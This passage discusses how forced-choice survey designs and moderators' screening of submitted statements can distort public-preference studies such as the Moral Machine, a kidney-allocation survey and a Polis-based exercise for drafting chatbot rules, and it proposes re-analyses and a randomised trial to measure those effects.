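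In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) report several studies that offered equal treatment as a third answer. They concluded that the apparent preference for treating lives unequally came from the forced choice. Without that third answer, a respondent who thinks a patient's or pedestrian's sex should be irrelevant still has to pick someone, and researchers may read the pick as a preference.

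The comparison is an imperfect test of the missing answer because the form of the question also changed. The Moral Machine's main task presented particular accidents, while Bigman and Gray asked more directly how cars should treat different kinds of people. Someone might support equal treatment as a rule and still want to save the child in a particular accident. The Moral Machine's website also had an optional page where people could set a slider for each characteristic, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment, so the researchers had excluded that answer only from the dilemmas.

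The kidney survey forced a choice in the same way. Between the younger drinker and the older patient, the predicted split is about 60 to 40 in favour of the younger. Suppose that 40 of every 100 respondents would have preferred to flip a coin, and that they split evenly when forced to choose. Then only 40 favoured the younger patient, 20 favoured the older one, and 40 favoured neither. A program based on the forced choices would pick the younger patient every time, although 60 of the 100 respondents had not wanted that patient to have priority. A hospital that knew this might decide to draw lots instead.

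### How to measure the effect

Researchers could begin with the votes they already have. The Computational Democracy Project says a Polis data export contains every statement, its agree and disagree counts, and a complete history of who voted on what and when. For the chatbot experiment, a researcher could delete one accepted statement, run the grouping software again, rescore the remaining statements, and see whether the top 95 ideas had changed. Repeating this for all 275 statements would show how often removing one statement changes which others reach the top 95. Deleting all the divisive seed statements together would be especially informative because so many people voted on them.

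The researcher could then put back any rejected statement that had received enough votes. The voting history would show which ones participants had seen before moderators removed them. The researcher would need new participants to vote on statements that had no votes.

This re-analysis would probably underestimate the effect of screening, because it keeps the votes fixed. If moderators had removed a statement at the start, the software would have shown participants other statements in its place, and they might have written different proposals.

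Researchers could do a similar exercise with the kidney survey. In 12 of its 28 pairs, both patients are the same age. The 289 respondents made 3,468 choices within those pairs, and researchers could use them to estimate the weights for drinking and cancer without any influence from a difference in age. Freedman and colleagues have published their simulation code, so others could run it with the resulting ranking and compare who gets a kidney. Respondents still saw the patients' ages, so this would not reproduce a survey that never mentioned age.

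Testing the effect of dependants requires a new survey. Researchers could randomly assign respondents to see patients described by the original three features or by those features plus dependants. To keep the surveys the same length, each person in the second group would see 28 of the 120 possible pairs, including a few shown to everyone in that group. If the true probability of choosing the younger drinker over the older patient were 0.60 in one group and 0.43 in the other, about 130 answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Researchers could then simulate transplants under each group's weights to see whether the difference would affect patients.

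For statements, a randomised trial could work as follows:

1. One group of participants submits statements, and organisers remove only gibberish and exact duplicates.
2. Organisers prepare two lists from the same submissions. For the stricter list, they apply all the chatbot experiment's criteria. For the looser one, they remove only hateful statements.
3. They randomly assign new participants to four separate conversations, two for each list, and ensure that every statement gets a minimum number of votes.
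4. They calculate consensus in the same way each time and apply a cutoff that they chose before the vote.
5. They compare the resulting rules, then train several models on each set and test them with prompts relevant to the rules that differ.

The researchers need to run two conversations with the same list, because different people will produce somewhat different rules even under identical screening. They have to know how large this variation is before they can attribute any difference to moderation. Training several models on each set of rules similarly shows how much models differ by chance.

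The trial would be expensive but feasible. If the looser list had 400 statements and each needed 100 votes, a conversation would need nearly 1,200 people at the chatbot experiment's average of 34 votes per person. Four conversations of that size would need about 4,700 people, not counting those who wrote the statements. Researchers could reduce the cost by testing only the statements whose exclusion they thought most likely to change the result.

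Both lists leave out hateful statements, so the main trial would not measure the effect of excluding them. The researchers could ask a separate group of adults, who had agreed to read such material, to vote on those statements and a sample of ordinary ones. This would show, without training a chatbot on any hateful statements, whether any of them could have passed.
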